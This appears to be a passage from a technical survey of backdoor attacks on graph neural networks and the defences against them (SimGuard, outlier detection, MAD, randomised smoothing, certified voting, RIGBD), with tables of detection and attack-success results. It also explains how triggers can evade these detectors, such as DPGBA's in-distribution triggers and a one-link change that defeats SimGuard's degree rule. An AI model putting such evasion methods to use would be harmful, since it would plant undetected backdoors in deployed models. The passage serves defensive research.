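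Wu and colleagues then deleted the 20% of edges connecting the least similar nodes in each condensed graph. They tested four datasets, each condensed to three sizes. With GCond, accuracy fell by a larger proportion than attack success in ten of the twelve settings, and by more percentage points in eight. For one condensed version of the citation graph CiteSeer, accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 40.4%, while attack success dropped from 100% to 71.7%.

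The trade-off was much milder with GCond-X, a variant that trains the GNN without the condensed graph's edges; accuracy fell by a larger proportion than attack success in only two of its twelve settings. The attack still succeeded on at least 65% of triggered nodes in every setting with either method.

Edge-level scores make little sense here because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the condensed graph has no explicit trigger. Recall is therefore undefined, and every deleted edge is a false positive.

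### SimGuard: triggers that resemble each other

UGBA defeats Prune by making each trigger similar to its own target node. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared triggers with one another rather than with their target nodes. GTA's generator can make a different trigger for every node, but on Cora nearly all the triggers from GTA and DPGBA had almost identical features. UGBA's triggers varied more, though they were still much more alike than clean nodes were. The trigger nodes also tended to have the same number of links.

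Their defence, SimGuard, uses these similarities to find trigger nodes:

1. It clusters the nodes by their features with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. The standard settings require at least ten nodes within a distance of 0.01. SimGuard flags a cluster if the variance of its nodes' degrees is below 0.001.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs features, on the remaining nodes. The nodes with the smallest reconstruction errors, equal to 10% of the total, become a reference set of presumably clean nodes.
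3. It scores every node by its average distance from the reference set, sorts the scores and flags every node above the largest gap between neighbouring scores.
4. It trains a classifier to separate the flagged nodes from a sample of the reference set. The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls the representations of nodes in the same group together and pushes the two groups apart. The classifier can then remove triggers from unseen graphs too.

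For a node with features $x$ and reference nodes $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the distance score in step 3 is

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_1+\lVert y_i\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on the size of the features. If $x=(10,10)$ and $y=(1,1)$, the cosine similarity is a perfect 1, but the distance is 18/22, or 0.82. This probably helps against UGBA, whose trigger nodes have abnormally large feature values.

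### SimGuard's detection results

Liu and colleagues report recall and precision for trigger nodes, not edges, and they count only the trigger nodes directly linked to a target node. They count a trigger's other nodes as neither poisoned nor clean, so flagging those nodes doesn't affect the scores. They compared SimGuard with three other detectors, Prune, OD and RIGBD. OD removes nodes whose features an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and RIGBD is the random edge-removal method from Zhang and colleagues. Each cell below gives recall, then precision, on the training graph, in percent.

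| Graph and attack | Prune | OD | RIGBD | SimGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GTA | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Cora, UGBA | 0 / 0 | 100 / 15.2 | 10 / 33.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Cora, DPGBA | 90 / under 1 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 1.8 | 100 / 100 |
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 3.4 | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 99.4 |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 1.9 / 0 | 100 / 3.4 | 98.1 / 99.4 | 100 / 99.4 |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 98.8 |

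(The Prune entry for DPGBA on Cora is an interpretation, because the published tables seem to mix fractions with percentages.)

Prune had 100% recall against GTA on Cora, but it also raised many false alarms. If there were ten target nodes, as in Dai and colleagues' setup, its precision of 0.86% implies that it flagged about 1,160 nodes, more than half of the training graph. At test time, recall was almost the same and precision was 13.65%, but triggers are much more common then because half of the test nodes receive one.

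These node-level figures are also the closest available substitute for edge-level ones. When a single edge attaches each trigger, a defense that misses the trigger node also leaves that edge in place. Prune's edge-level recall against UGBA on Cora was therefore probably close to zero as well.

SimGuard had 100% recall and at least 93% precision on the training graph for every combination of four attacks and six datasets. Its precision was lower when there were fewer triggers. With 20 DPGBA triggers on PubMed, it was 83%, or four false alarms.

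The comparison may understate how well the rival methods perform. Zhang and colleagues report 100% recall and precision for RIGBD against DPGBA on Cora, where Liu and colleagues found a precision of 1.8%. Published attack success rates for Prune also conflict. SimGuard's scores depend on its settings. When Liu and colleagues varied the clustering parameters, recall stayed at 100%, but they report only that detection accuracy stayed above 25%. Small clusters were the main problem, because some clean nodes also have near-duplicates.

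### Attack success and recovery

With SimGuard, attack success on Cora was 5.8% for GTA and UGBA and 0.9% for DPGBA. On Flickr, DPGBA still succeeded on 86.1% of triggered nodes, compared with 87.1% without a defence, even though SimGuard had found all the triggers in the training graph with 98% precision. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the low accuracy of models on Flickr, because the models put many of these nodes in the target class even without a trigger.

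They therefore propose another measure, the defence recovery rate, which they describe as the share of attacked nodes whose predictions return to what they were before the attack. SimGuard's recovery rate in the Flickr test was 99.8%. (Their printed formula is different. It counts only nodes that both models place outside the target class, which could hardly give 99.8% when 86% of triggered nodes are in that class.)

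This measure separates defences that remove the trigger from those that only train the model to avoid the target class. Against UGBA on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD and SimGuard both reduced attack success to nearly zero, but their recovery rates were 0.6% and 99.0%. Liu and colleagues derive an expected recovery rate for the avoidance approach,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DRR}]=\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of target nodes that the model would have put in the target class anyway. The derivation assumes that the trigger completely dominates a node's features and that the other classes are equally likely to replace the target class. For seven equally common classes, the formula gives 14%. When they gave RIGBD a perfect list of target nodes on Cora, it recovered 16% under both GTA and UGBA. On PubMed the formula gives 33% for equal classes, but the same version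 of RIGBD recovered 79% under UGBA, so the assumptions do not always hold.

### Attacks designed to evade SimGuard

An attacker who knows about SimGuard can try to make the triggers more varied. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for similarity between triggers to the attacker's training loss. On Cora, PubMed and Physics (a co-authorship graph), SimGuard still had 100% precision and at least 96.8% recall at all three penalty strengths. The strongest penalty also weakened the attack on Cora, which succeeded on only 59% of triggered nodes with no defence in place.

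They conclude that an attacker cannot easily bypass SimGuard without making the attack much less successful. One result does not fit this conclusion, because with the middle penalty on Cora, the defence reduced attack success only from 99.6% to 81.8%. The 81.8% may be a misprint, since the recovery rate for the same test was 94.8%.

The penalty also doesn't affect the degree rule in step 1, which looks easy to evade. Suppose 40 trigger nodes have identical features and the same number of links. If the attacker adds one link to one of them, the variance of their degrees becomes $\frac{1}{40}\times\frac{39}{40}$, or 0.024, which is 24 times the limit. SimGuard would no longer flag the cluster and would have to rely on the distance score, which might work poorly against DPGBA's in-distribution triggers.

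Step 3 flags at least one node even when nobody has attacked the graph, because a sorted list of distance scores always has a largest gap.

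## Outlier detection: OD and MAD

An outlier detector compares each node with patterns common across the whole graph, whereas Prune compares a trigger node with its target node and SimGuard compares triggers with one another. Zhang and Dai built a defence called OD (for "outlier detection") and used it to show that the triggers of GTA and UGBA are easy to remove. They designed DPGBA to get past OD.

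### The graph autoencoder behind OD

OD finds outliers with DOMINANT, a detector that Kaize Ding and colleagues published in 2019. DOMINANT is a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses every node into a short vector and is trained to rebuild the graph from those vectors. Its encoder is a GCN, so the vector $z_i$ summarises node $i$ and its neighbourhood. One decoder rebuilds the node's features. Another estimates the probability of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ by passing the product $z_i^\top z_j$ through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

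Training needs no labels, because it only minimises the difference between the original graph and the rebuilt one. A short vector has no room for every detail, so the network learns regularities that many nodes share and does worse on rare ones. The anomaly score of a node is its reconstruction error:

$$s_i=(1-\alpha)\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2+\alpha\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2$$

Here $a_i$ is the node's row of the adjacency matrix, $x_i$ is its feature vector, and the hats mark the rebuilt versions. The first term is the structure error, the second is the feature error, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) sets the balance between them.

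Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a clean node has four neighbours. If the decoder gives each of those edges a probability of 0.9, and gives 500 absent edges a probability of 0.01 each, the structure error is $\sqrt{4\times0.1^2+500\times0.01^2}$, or 0.3. With a feature error of 0.5, the node scores 0.4. Suppose also that clean feature vectors have length 1, and that a trigger node's vector has the same direction as its target's but length 10. If the decoder rebuilds a vector of length 1, the feature error is at least 9, so the score is at least 4.5 even if the structure error is zero. Prune would miss this node because it ignores vector length.

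### OD's cutoff and what it implies for precision

OD has four steps:

1. Train DOMINANT on the poisoned training graph, triggers included.
2. Set a threshold $\tau$ that 3% of the nodes exceed, and delete those nodes.
3. Train the GNN on the remaining graph.
4. At test time, keep the autoencoder and $\tau$ fixed, score the test nodes and their triggers, and delete every node above $\tau$.

Zhang and Dai note that $\tau$ can be tuned for each dataset, but they use 3% on all four. Flagging a fixed share $q$ limits precision to $p/q$, where $p$ is the prevalence. The table shows this limit for trigger nodes, using their attack budgets and three nodes per trigger.

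| Graph | Target nodes | Trigger nodes | Nodes flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 30 | 66 | 45% |
| PubMed | 40 | 120 | 477 | 25% |
| Flickr | 160 | 480 | 2,156 | 22% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 1,695 | 4,115 | 41% |

Even a perfect ranking would therefore flag between 1.2 and 3.5 clean nodes for each trigger node. With a larger budget, the cutoff limits recall instead. Zhang and colleagues used 40 target nodes on Cora, which means 120 trigger nodes, but a 3% cutoff flags only 69 nodes, so OD would miss at least 51 trigger nodes. It could still disconnect every trigger by catching the 40 trigger nodes that attach directly to target nodes.

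Precision is much higher at test time because trigger nodes are more common there. Suppose OD catches all 30 trigger nodes in the Cora training graph along with 36 clean nodes, or 1.7% of the clean ones. Half of the test graph's 542 ordinary nodes receive triggers, which add 813 trigger nodes. At the same rates, OD would flag all 813 and only nine clean nodes. Its precision would be 99%, compared with 45% in training.

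### Results against three attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested OD alongside their own defence, RIGBD. All figures are percentages.

| Graph and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, OD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GTA | 98.98 | 0.04 | 82.58 | 83.47 |
| Cora, UGBA | 98.76 | 0.03 | 83.42 | 83.65 |
| Cora, DPGBA | 97.72 | 94.33 | 83.34 | 83.58 |
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 75.34 | 0.01 | 65.76 | 65.23 |
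| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 98.82 | 0.01 | 63.95 | 65.35 |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 95.63 | 93.30 | 65.72 | 65.47 |

OD nearly eliminated GTA and UGBA but had little effect on DPGBA. Not all other tests agree. Pan and Chen measured a 59.6% success rate for GTA on Cora under OD.

### How in-distribution triggers remove the signal

DPGBA trains its generator against a detector, which needs examples of ordinary nodes. Real graphs contain outliers too, and if the detector learned to accept those, the generator could imitate them. Zhang and Dai therefore run DOMINANT on the clean graph and keep only nodes whose error is below $\mu+\gamma\delta$, where $\mu$ and $\delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors. They set $\gamma$ to 1 on Cora and 0.01 on the other three graphs, so almost all of the detector's examples on those three have below-average error.

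On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's trigger nodes had reconstruction errors close to the average for clean nodes. OD's cutoff is far above that average, so the nodes it deletes are mostly clean outliers. If trigger nodes had the same distribution of errors as clean nodes, OD would flag 3% of them, and its precision would equal the prevalence, which is 1.2% on OGB-arxiv. Because DPGBA's triggers cluster near the average, OD's actual recall and precision are probably lower. Lowering the cutoff to the average might catch half of the trigger nodes, but it would also flag about half of the graph.

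Switching to another outlier detector does not help much against DPGBA. Zhang and Dai tried six, five of which use autoencoders, and the attack still succeeded on at least 90.9% of triggered nodes on every graph. The largest reduction was 3.4 percentage points. When they removed DPGBA's in-distribution constraint, OD eliminated almost all of its triggers on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, which suggests that the constraint protects them. However, giving the constraint more weight lowers the attack's success rate when there is no defence.

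Random triggers can also evade OD if their features are realistic. On Cora, the version of SBA that draws features from a fitted normal distribution succeeded on 45.3% of triggered nodes without a defence and 44.1% with OD. Yang and colleagues use the opposite cue and treat a node as suspicious if its hidden features are unusually easy to reconstruct from its neighbours.

### Why low attack success does not reveal precision

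Zhang and Dai report attack success and clean accuracy for OD, but not recall or precision. Their results on unattacked graphs show how little clean accuracy depends on precision. OD deletes 3% of the nodes even without an attack, about 65 on Cora and 4,064 on OGB-arxiv. All of these deletions are false positives, but average accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points on any of the four graphs.

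OD also deletes triggers at test time, so a model with a working backdoor can show a low attack success rate even if OD missed the triggers in the training graph. Yang and colleagues apply OD only during training, so that all the defences they compare follow the same protocol. Zhang and Dai's way of counting successes may also lower the rate. They report exactly 0% for GTA and UGBA under OD in every run, which is lower than even a model with no backdoor would normally score. They probably count an attack as failed whenever OD deletes the trigger.

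When Liu and colleagues compared OD with SimGuard, OD had full recall against GTA and UGBA but low precision. Its precision on OGB-arxiv was 3.4%. If there were 160 target nodes, which would fit their recall figures, OD also flagged about 4,500 clean nodes.

### MAD: three anomaly cues

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, look for other ways in which in-distribution triggers differ from ordinary nodes. On PubMed, they found that the average value of each feature was very different between trigger nodes and ordinary nodes, even with DPGBA. They attribute this to unnatural values produced by the layers of the small neural network that generates the triggers. This suggests that a node can have an ordinary reconstruction error and still have odd features, although a difference between averages does not show how much individual nodes overlap.

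Their defence, MAD (multidimensional anomaly detection), trains two GNNs on the poisoned graph. One produces an embedding $h_i$ for each node, and the other, a "shadow" model, produces class probabilities $\hat y_i$. MAD then computes three quantities:

$$\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2},\qquad D_{ij}=\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert_2,\qquad H_i=-\sum_{c=1}^{k}\hat y_i^{c}\log\hat y_i^{c}$$

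- **Feature values:** $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the node's $m$ feature values, whose mean is $\mu_i$. MAD flags the nodes with the highest values.
- **Embeddings:** $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of two linked nodes. MAD flags the edges with the largest distances.
- **Class probabilities:** $H_i$ is the entropy of the prediction over $k$ classes, which is low when the model is confident. MAD flags the nodes with the lowest values, because a backdoored model assigns trigger and target nodes to the target class with high confidence.

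MAD deletes the flagged nodes, all their edges, and the flagged edges. The cutoff for each cue is the most extreme 3% on Cora and PubMed and 1% on the two larger graphs.

Each cue can produce false alarms. Cora's features record only which words occur in a paper, so $\sigma_i$ depends entirely on the number of words, and clean papers with unusual word counts stand out. Clean nodes that are easy to classify also typically have low entropy. With seven classes, entropy is 1.95 if all are equally likely, but only 0.07 if the model gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly.

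The table shows attack success rates with MAD as the defence, in percent, averaged over three types of GNN. Without a defence, the rates ranged from 79% to nearly 100%.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | Clean-label UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.76 | 2.07 | 3.76 | 0.53 |
| PubMed | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Flickr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

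MAD also works on clean-label attacks because it does not look for changed labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy. The largest drop was 1.5 percentage points, from 65.4% to 63.9%, under clean-label UGBA on OGB-arxiv. In every other test, accuracy fell by less than 0.7 points or rose slightly. On PubMed, DPGBA's success rate against MAD never exceeded 1.3% with triggers of one to five nodes or with 20 to 60 target nodes.

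DPGBA's success rate of 0.53% on Cora is surprisingly low. DPGBA works about a third of the time there even on a model with no backdoor, and MAD has no training step that teaches the model to resist triggers, so MAD probably prunes the test graph as well. The comparison with OD is also weak evidence, because many of Zhao and colleagues' OD figures match those in earlier papers that used different budgets.

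### Joining the cues with "or" or "and"

Zhao and colleagues report no recall or precision for MAD. Its precision depends partly on how it combines its three cues. They write that MAD removes nodes that "exceed the three thresholds", which could mean all three or any one of them. Any one seems more likely, since one cue flags edges and the other two flag nodes.

On Cora with ten target nodes, the feature and entropy cues would each flag 66 nodes. If both lists included all 30 trigger nodes but had no clean nodes in common, MAD would delete 102 nodes. Its precision for trigger nodes would be 29%, compared with 45% for either cue alone.

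Combining cues with "or" never lowers recall, and combining them with "and" never raises it. The effect on precision depends on whether the cues flag the same clean nodes. For example, consider OGB-arxiv with 1,695 trigger nodes and three cues, each with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Assume that the cues miss trigger nodes independently.

| Nodes to flag | Recall | Precision if false alarms are independent | Precision if all cues flag the same clean nodes |
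|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by one chosen cue | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Those flagged by any cue ("or") | 99% | 29% | 55% |
| Those flagged by at least two cues | 90% | 97% | 53% |
| Those flagged by all three cues ("and") | 51% | almost 100% | 39% |

If the cues' false alarms are independent, flagging nodes that any cue picks out ("or") raises recall but lowers precision, while flagging only nodes that every cue picks out ("and") raises precision but lowers recall. If the false alarms coincide, "or" improves both measures and "and" makes both worse. Requiring two of the three cues improves both in either case, but by much more when the false alarms are independent. Real graphs are probably somewhere in between, since a clean node with strange features often has a strange embedding too.

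Zhao and colleagues tested each cue alone against DPGBA. Every cue greatly reduced attack success on all four graphs. The highest remaining success rate was about 15%, with the embedding cue on OGB-arxiv. If single cues disable most triggers, joining them with "or" can add little recall against this attack, while each extra cue can add false alarms. Several cues may still help against an attacker who has learned to evade one, but Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade MAD.

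DPGBA's success rate on Cora and Flickr ranged from more than 80% to less than 1%, depending on where Zhao and colleagues set the entropy cutoff. They recommend tuning the cutoffs for each dataset. A defender cannot use attack success to do this, because measuring it requires the attacker's trigger. Clean accuracy does not help either, because it stayed about the same at every cutoff they tried.

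## Randomised smoothing: a defence that flags nothing

OD and MAD delete the nodes that look least ordinary, so an attacker can escape them by making triggers look ordinary. Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on how nodes look. The defender makes many copies of the graph, deletes edges at random from each, classifies each copy and takes a vote. A trigger that depends on one or two edges will be missing from many of the copies.

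### Voting over damaged copies

To classify a node, the defender goes through four steps:

1. Copy the graph and delete each edge with probability $b$, the drop rate.
2. Run the trained GNN on the copy and record the class it predicts for the node.
3. Repeat both steps many times, with new random deletions each time.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

Some versions add random noise to the node features instead of deleting edges.

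Zaixi Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) were the first to try this against graph backdoors, in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced SBA. They worked on graph classification, where the vote decides the label of a whole graph. In each of their 100 copies, they kept the connection status of a random 10% of node pairs and treated all other pairs as unconnected, which amounts to a drop rate of 0.9.

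A GNN trained on intact graphs performs poorly on such sparse graphs. On a Twitter dataset, where each graph shows the accounts around one user and the task is to spot fake users, the smoothed model was only 43% accurate and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Training the GNN on thinned graphs as well raised accuracy to 69% and cut attack success to 35%, not far above the 24% measured for an unsmoothed model that had never been poisoned.

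The benefit depended on trigger size. With triggers 20% the size of an average Twitter graph, smoothing lowered attack success by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two points. With triggers of 30%, it lowered attack success by less than one point. A 20% trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 edges, of which about six remain in a typical copy. A 30% trigger has 19 nodes and about 137 edges, of which about 14 remain. Smoothing thins large triggers without removing them, and a GNN trained on thinned graphs may learn to recognise the edges that are left.

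### What a certificate guarantees

Smoothing also allows a certificate, a proof that no trigger up to a certain size, whatever its design, can change the result of the vote for a particular input.

Suppose an attacker connects a trigger to a test node with $m$ edges. All $m$ edges are missing from a copy with probability $b^m$, and in those copies the trigger has no effect on the node's prediction. The attacker can therefore change at most a share $1-b^m$ of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that share. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two classes' shares of the vote without the trigger, the result cannot change as long as

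$$p_A - p_B > 2\,(1-b^m)$$

The table shows the lead that the winning class needs, in percentage points.

| Edges to the trigger | $b$ = 0.5 | $b$ = 0.7 | $b$ = 0.8 | $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 72 | 38 |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 98 | 54 |

A drop rate of 0.5 certifies nothing, because the lead would have to exceed 100 points.

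Zaixi Zhang and colleagues use the same argument for whole graphs. Let $s$ be the number of node pairs in a graph, $z$ the number that each copy keeps and $R$ the number of pairs the trigger changes. The certificate holds if

$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5-\underline{p})\binom{s}{z}$$

Dividing the left side by $\binom{s}{z}$ gives the probability that a copy avoids every changed pair. The defender cannot know the winning class's exact share of the vote, so $\underline{p}$ is a 99.9% confidence lower bound on that share, estimated from the sampled copies.

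At their settings, this certificate covers triggers of at most three nodes, however large the graph. Even if all 100 copies agree, $\underline{p}$ is 93.3%, so the probability of avoiding the trigger must exceed 56.7% for the certificate to hold. Each changed pair multiplies that probability by about 0.9, which gives 59% for five pairs and 53% for six. A three-node trigger changes up to three pairs, but a four-node trigger can change six. The 39-point reduction against 13-node triggers is an experimental result without a proof.

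The certificate guarantees only that a trigger will not change the smoothed model's answer, which may be wrong even without the trigger. It also treats the trained model as fixed, so it covers a trigger added at test time but not the poisoning of the training graph.

### The arithmetic of a single trigger edge

In the simplest node-level attack, the trigger is attached to the node by one edge, which survives each draw with probability $1-b$. If the backdoored GNN predicts the target class whenever that edge is present and the node's true class otherwise, the target class gets a fraction of about $1-b$ of the votes.

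With many copies, the outcome changes abruptly at $b=0.5$. Below that rate, the trigger appears in most copies and the attack nearly always wins the vote. Above it, the attack nearly always fails. At exactly 0.5, it wins half the time, however many copies the defender uses. The change is already steep with 21 copies, where the attack would win 97% of the votes at $b=0.3$, 2.6% at $b=0.7$ and 0.1% at $b=0.8$.

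Zhang and colleagues compared smoothing with their own defence, RIGBD, which also drops edges at random but does so to find target nodes. The last three columns give the range of attack success rates they measured across GTA, UGBA and DPGBA.

| Drop rate | Edge survives a draw | Predicted success, 21 votes | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 51–54% | 42–49% | 40–43% |
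| 0.7 | 30% | 2.6% | 41–47% | 33–38% | 30–33% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.1% | 34–38% | 25–28% | 23–26% |

(The 0.5 in the first row is the rate they state for RIGBD in the same experiment. Their appendix describes smoothing with rates above 0.5, and a rate of 0.6 would fit the OGB-arxiv results better.)

The measured rates fall slowly, roughly in line with the chance that the edge survives a single draw, whereas a vote over many copies should make them collapse. This may be because the test used very few copies, or only one, for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number in their description of this baseline.

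Other factors could explain part of the gap. With seven classes, the target class can win with less than half of the votes, because the rest can split among the other classes. Some triggered nodes may also already belong to the target class, or look as if they do. Triggers with more edges are harder to remove, since a trigger with $m$ edges survives with probability $1-b^m$. With two edges and $b=0.7$, it appears in 51% of copies and should win slightly more often than it loses. But at $b=0.8$, even a three-edge trigger appears in just under half of the copies, so a large number of votes should still keep the attack's success rate below 50%, and close to zero for a one-edge trigger.

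### The cost in accuracy

On Cora, smoothing reduced clean accuracy from about 83% to 70–73% at a drop rate of 0.5 and to 65–66% at 0.8. On OGB-arxiv, it reduced clean accuracy from 64–66% to 58–59% at 0.5 and to 54–55% at 0.8.

On PubMed, accuracy hardly changed. The undefended GCN was about 85% accurate, and the smoothed models ranged from 84.6% to 86.4% across all three drop rates. Cora and PubMed both average between four and five links per node, so the number of links does not explain the difference. A node with four neighbours loses all of them in 6% of copies at $b=0.5$ and in 41% at $b=0.8$, and the GNN can then use only the node's own features. A PubMed paper's own text is probably enough to classify it in most cases. PubMed has three classes to Cora's seven, and its features are weighted word frequencies, while Cora's record only whether each word occurs.

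This makes smoothing more attractive on some graphs than on others, but attacks still succeed often on all of them. Even on PubMed, where the defender could raise the drop rate to 0.8 without hurting performance, the model still assigned one in four triggered nodes to the target class.

### Noise that leaves the trigger in place

Adding noise to features can fail in a different way, because each noisy copy still contains all the trigger edges. Khan, Miah and Bi (*BadImplant*, 2026) tested this version against their own attack on graph classification, which plants three triggers at once, each with its own target class. They made 100 copies of each test graph, added Gaussian noise to the node features and took a majority vote.

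On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, attack success stayed above 90% when the noise was strong enough to lower accuracy from 90% to 60%. On graphs made from the CIFAR-10 photographs, attack success was still around 80% after accuracy had fallen by half. On two sets of Reddit discussion graphs, it stayed near 99% at every noise level, and accuracy fell by less than five points. The noise probably altered the Reddit graphs very little, because their only node feature is the number of links, and the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is small for any node with more than a few links.

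Khan and colleagues describe smoothing as a certified defence, but they measured only attack success and accuracy. Their results are evidence against feature noise as a practical defence but do not contradict any certificate. Their triggers also make up 10% to 20% of an average graph, far more than the certificate of Zaixi Zhang and colleagues would cover.

### Which scores apply

Recall and precision are not meaningful for smoothing because both are calculated from a list of flagged nodes, which smoothing does not produce. Precision would be 0/0, which is undefined. Recall would be 0%, the same as for a detector that searched for poisoned nodes and missed them all, even though smoothing does not search for them.

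A single damaged copy resembles a detector of trigger edges, but a useless one, because it deletes trigger edges and clean edges at the same rate. Its recall and false positive rate are therefore both $b$, and its precision equals the prevalence of trigger edges. Cora has 5,429 edges, so if an attacker attached ten triggers by one edge each, those edges would make up about 0.2% of the deletions. Smoothing can tolerate such low precision because an edge missing from one copy may be present in the next.

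Smoothing can be compared directly with defences that flag nodes on attack success and clean accuracy. Against UGBA on Cora, attack success was 0.03% with OD and 54% with smoothing, while accuracy was 84% and 70% respectively. Against DPGBA, whose in-distribution triggers get past OD, smoothing had lower attack success than OD (51% against 94%) but also lower accuracy.

For defences with a certificate, researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers a given number of changes. Two such figures are comparable only if the attacker can make the same number and kinds of changes in both cases.

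### Certificates for a poisoned training graph

A defender can guard against poisoning during training by training many models on separate parts of the graph and letting them vote. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, do this with PGNNCert. A hash function, which turns a node's identifier into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigns the edges to 50 subgraphs. One GNN trains on each, and the 50 models vote on every test node.

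In the stronger of its two versions, PGNNCert splits each link into two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. A new node can then alter only one of the 50 models, however many links it has. Each altered model can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up. If the vote is 40 to 6, an attacker would have to alter at least 17 models to force a tie, and the certificate covers up to 17 changes when ties go to the leading class. No certificate can cover more than 25 changes. The guarantee is certain because the division involves no random sampling, whereas the guarantee from smoothing holds only with high confidence.

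PGNNCert takes its method of dividing graphs from *AGNNCert* (2025), by Jiate Li and Binghui Wang, which gives the same kind of guarantee for changes to nodes, edges and features at test time. A backdoor attack makes changes during both training and testing. The voting argument extends to such an attack if the models altered by poisoning and the subgraphs altered by the test-time trigger together stay within the limit.

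Li and colleagues report that accuracy on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, fell only from 73% to 68%. With 60 subgraphs, they certified that 58.8% of test nodes would still be classified correctly after 25 changes. For each of those nodes, the leading class must have been at least 50 votes ahead. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the defender has to train and run 50 or 60 models.

The margins may be this wide because the models barely use edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing Cora-ML's edges among more than 50 subgraphs leaves almost no connections in any of them. A GNN trained on such a subgraph works much like an ordinary neural network that uses only node features, and edge changes cannot affect that kind of network. PGNNCert's models also have the same features and labels, which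 makes them likely to agree.

Every PGNNCert model trains on all the labels, so a single false label can alter all 50 models, and the certificate does not cover label changes. That excludes standard backdoors, which change labels. The usual trigger budget is also too large for the certificate. Forty three-node triggers on Cora add 120 nodes, which would land in about 46 of the 50 subgraphs. The clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues built with ten one-node triggers are closer to what the method can handle. They would alter at most ten models in training and one subgraph at test time, so a node would be safe if its leading class were at least 23 votes ahead.

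Gosch and colleagues do cover false labels, by dividing the labels among the models too, but this leaves each model with few labels to train on. With 80 parts, an ensemble of GCNs on Cora-ML was only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on everything. Their method, ST-GPA, fills in each part with labels and edges predicted from that part alone, so a poisoned item still affects only one model. They report stronger guarantees on several datasets, with competitive accuracy. However, their proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels and edges, not nodes or their features. Neither guarantee covers a standard backdoor, which puts false labels on its target nodes and adds new trigger nodes.

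## RIGBD: finding target nodes by dropping edges at random

RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, drops edges at random to make many thinned copies of a graph and finds target nodes by how much their predictions vary between copies. Randomised smoothing also uses thinned copies, but only to take a vote over the predictions. If a model relies on a trigger to classify a node, the node's prediction should change sharply in the copies where the trigger's edge is missing. Most clean nodes have several neighbours that support the same prediction, so losing some neighbours should change the prediction less.

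### Scoring nodes by how much their predictions change

The simplest way to use this idea is to remove one edge at a time and measure how much the predictions change. Zhang and colleagues tried this against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, and predictions changed far more when a node lost its trigger edge than when it lost a clean one. But the method is slow, taking 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten copies of the graph with edges dropped at random. It also fails when two edges attach the trigger, because removing one leaves the trigger connected by the other.

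RIGBD therefore removes many edges at once:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included, but without the self-connections that a GCN normally has.
2. Delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and run the trained model on the remaining graph. If a node loses all its edges, restore them.
3. Repeat step 2 $K$ times, and score each labelled node by how much its predictions change.
4. Rank the nodes by score, and take the label of the top node as the target class.
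5. Go down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flag every node above that pair.
6. Train a new GNN that learns not to put the flagged nodes in the target class.

The standard settings are $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$. Each layer of the model in step 1 computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

which is the GCN formula with $A$ in place of $A+I$. Without this change, dropping edges would give more weight to a node's own features. In a simple average over a node and its four neighbours, the node's own share is 1/5, and it rises to 1/3 if two neighbours disappear. The prediction of a clean node could then shift just because its own features count for more.

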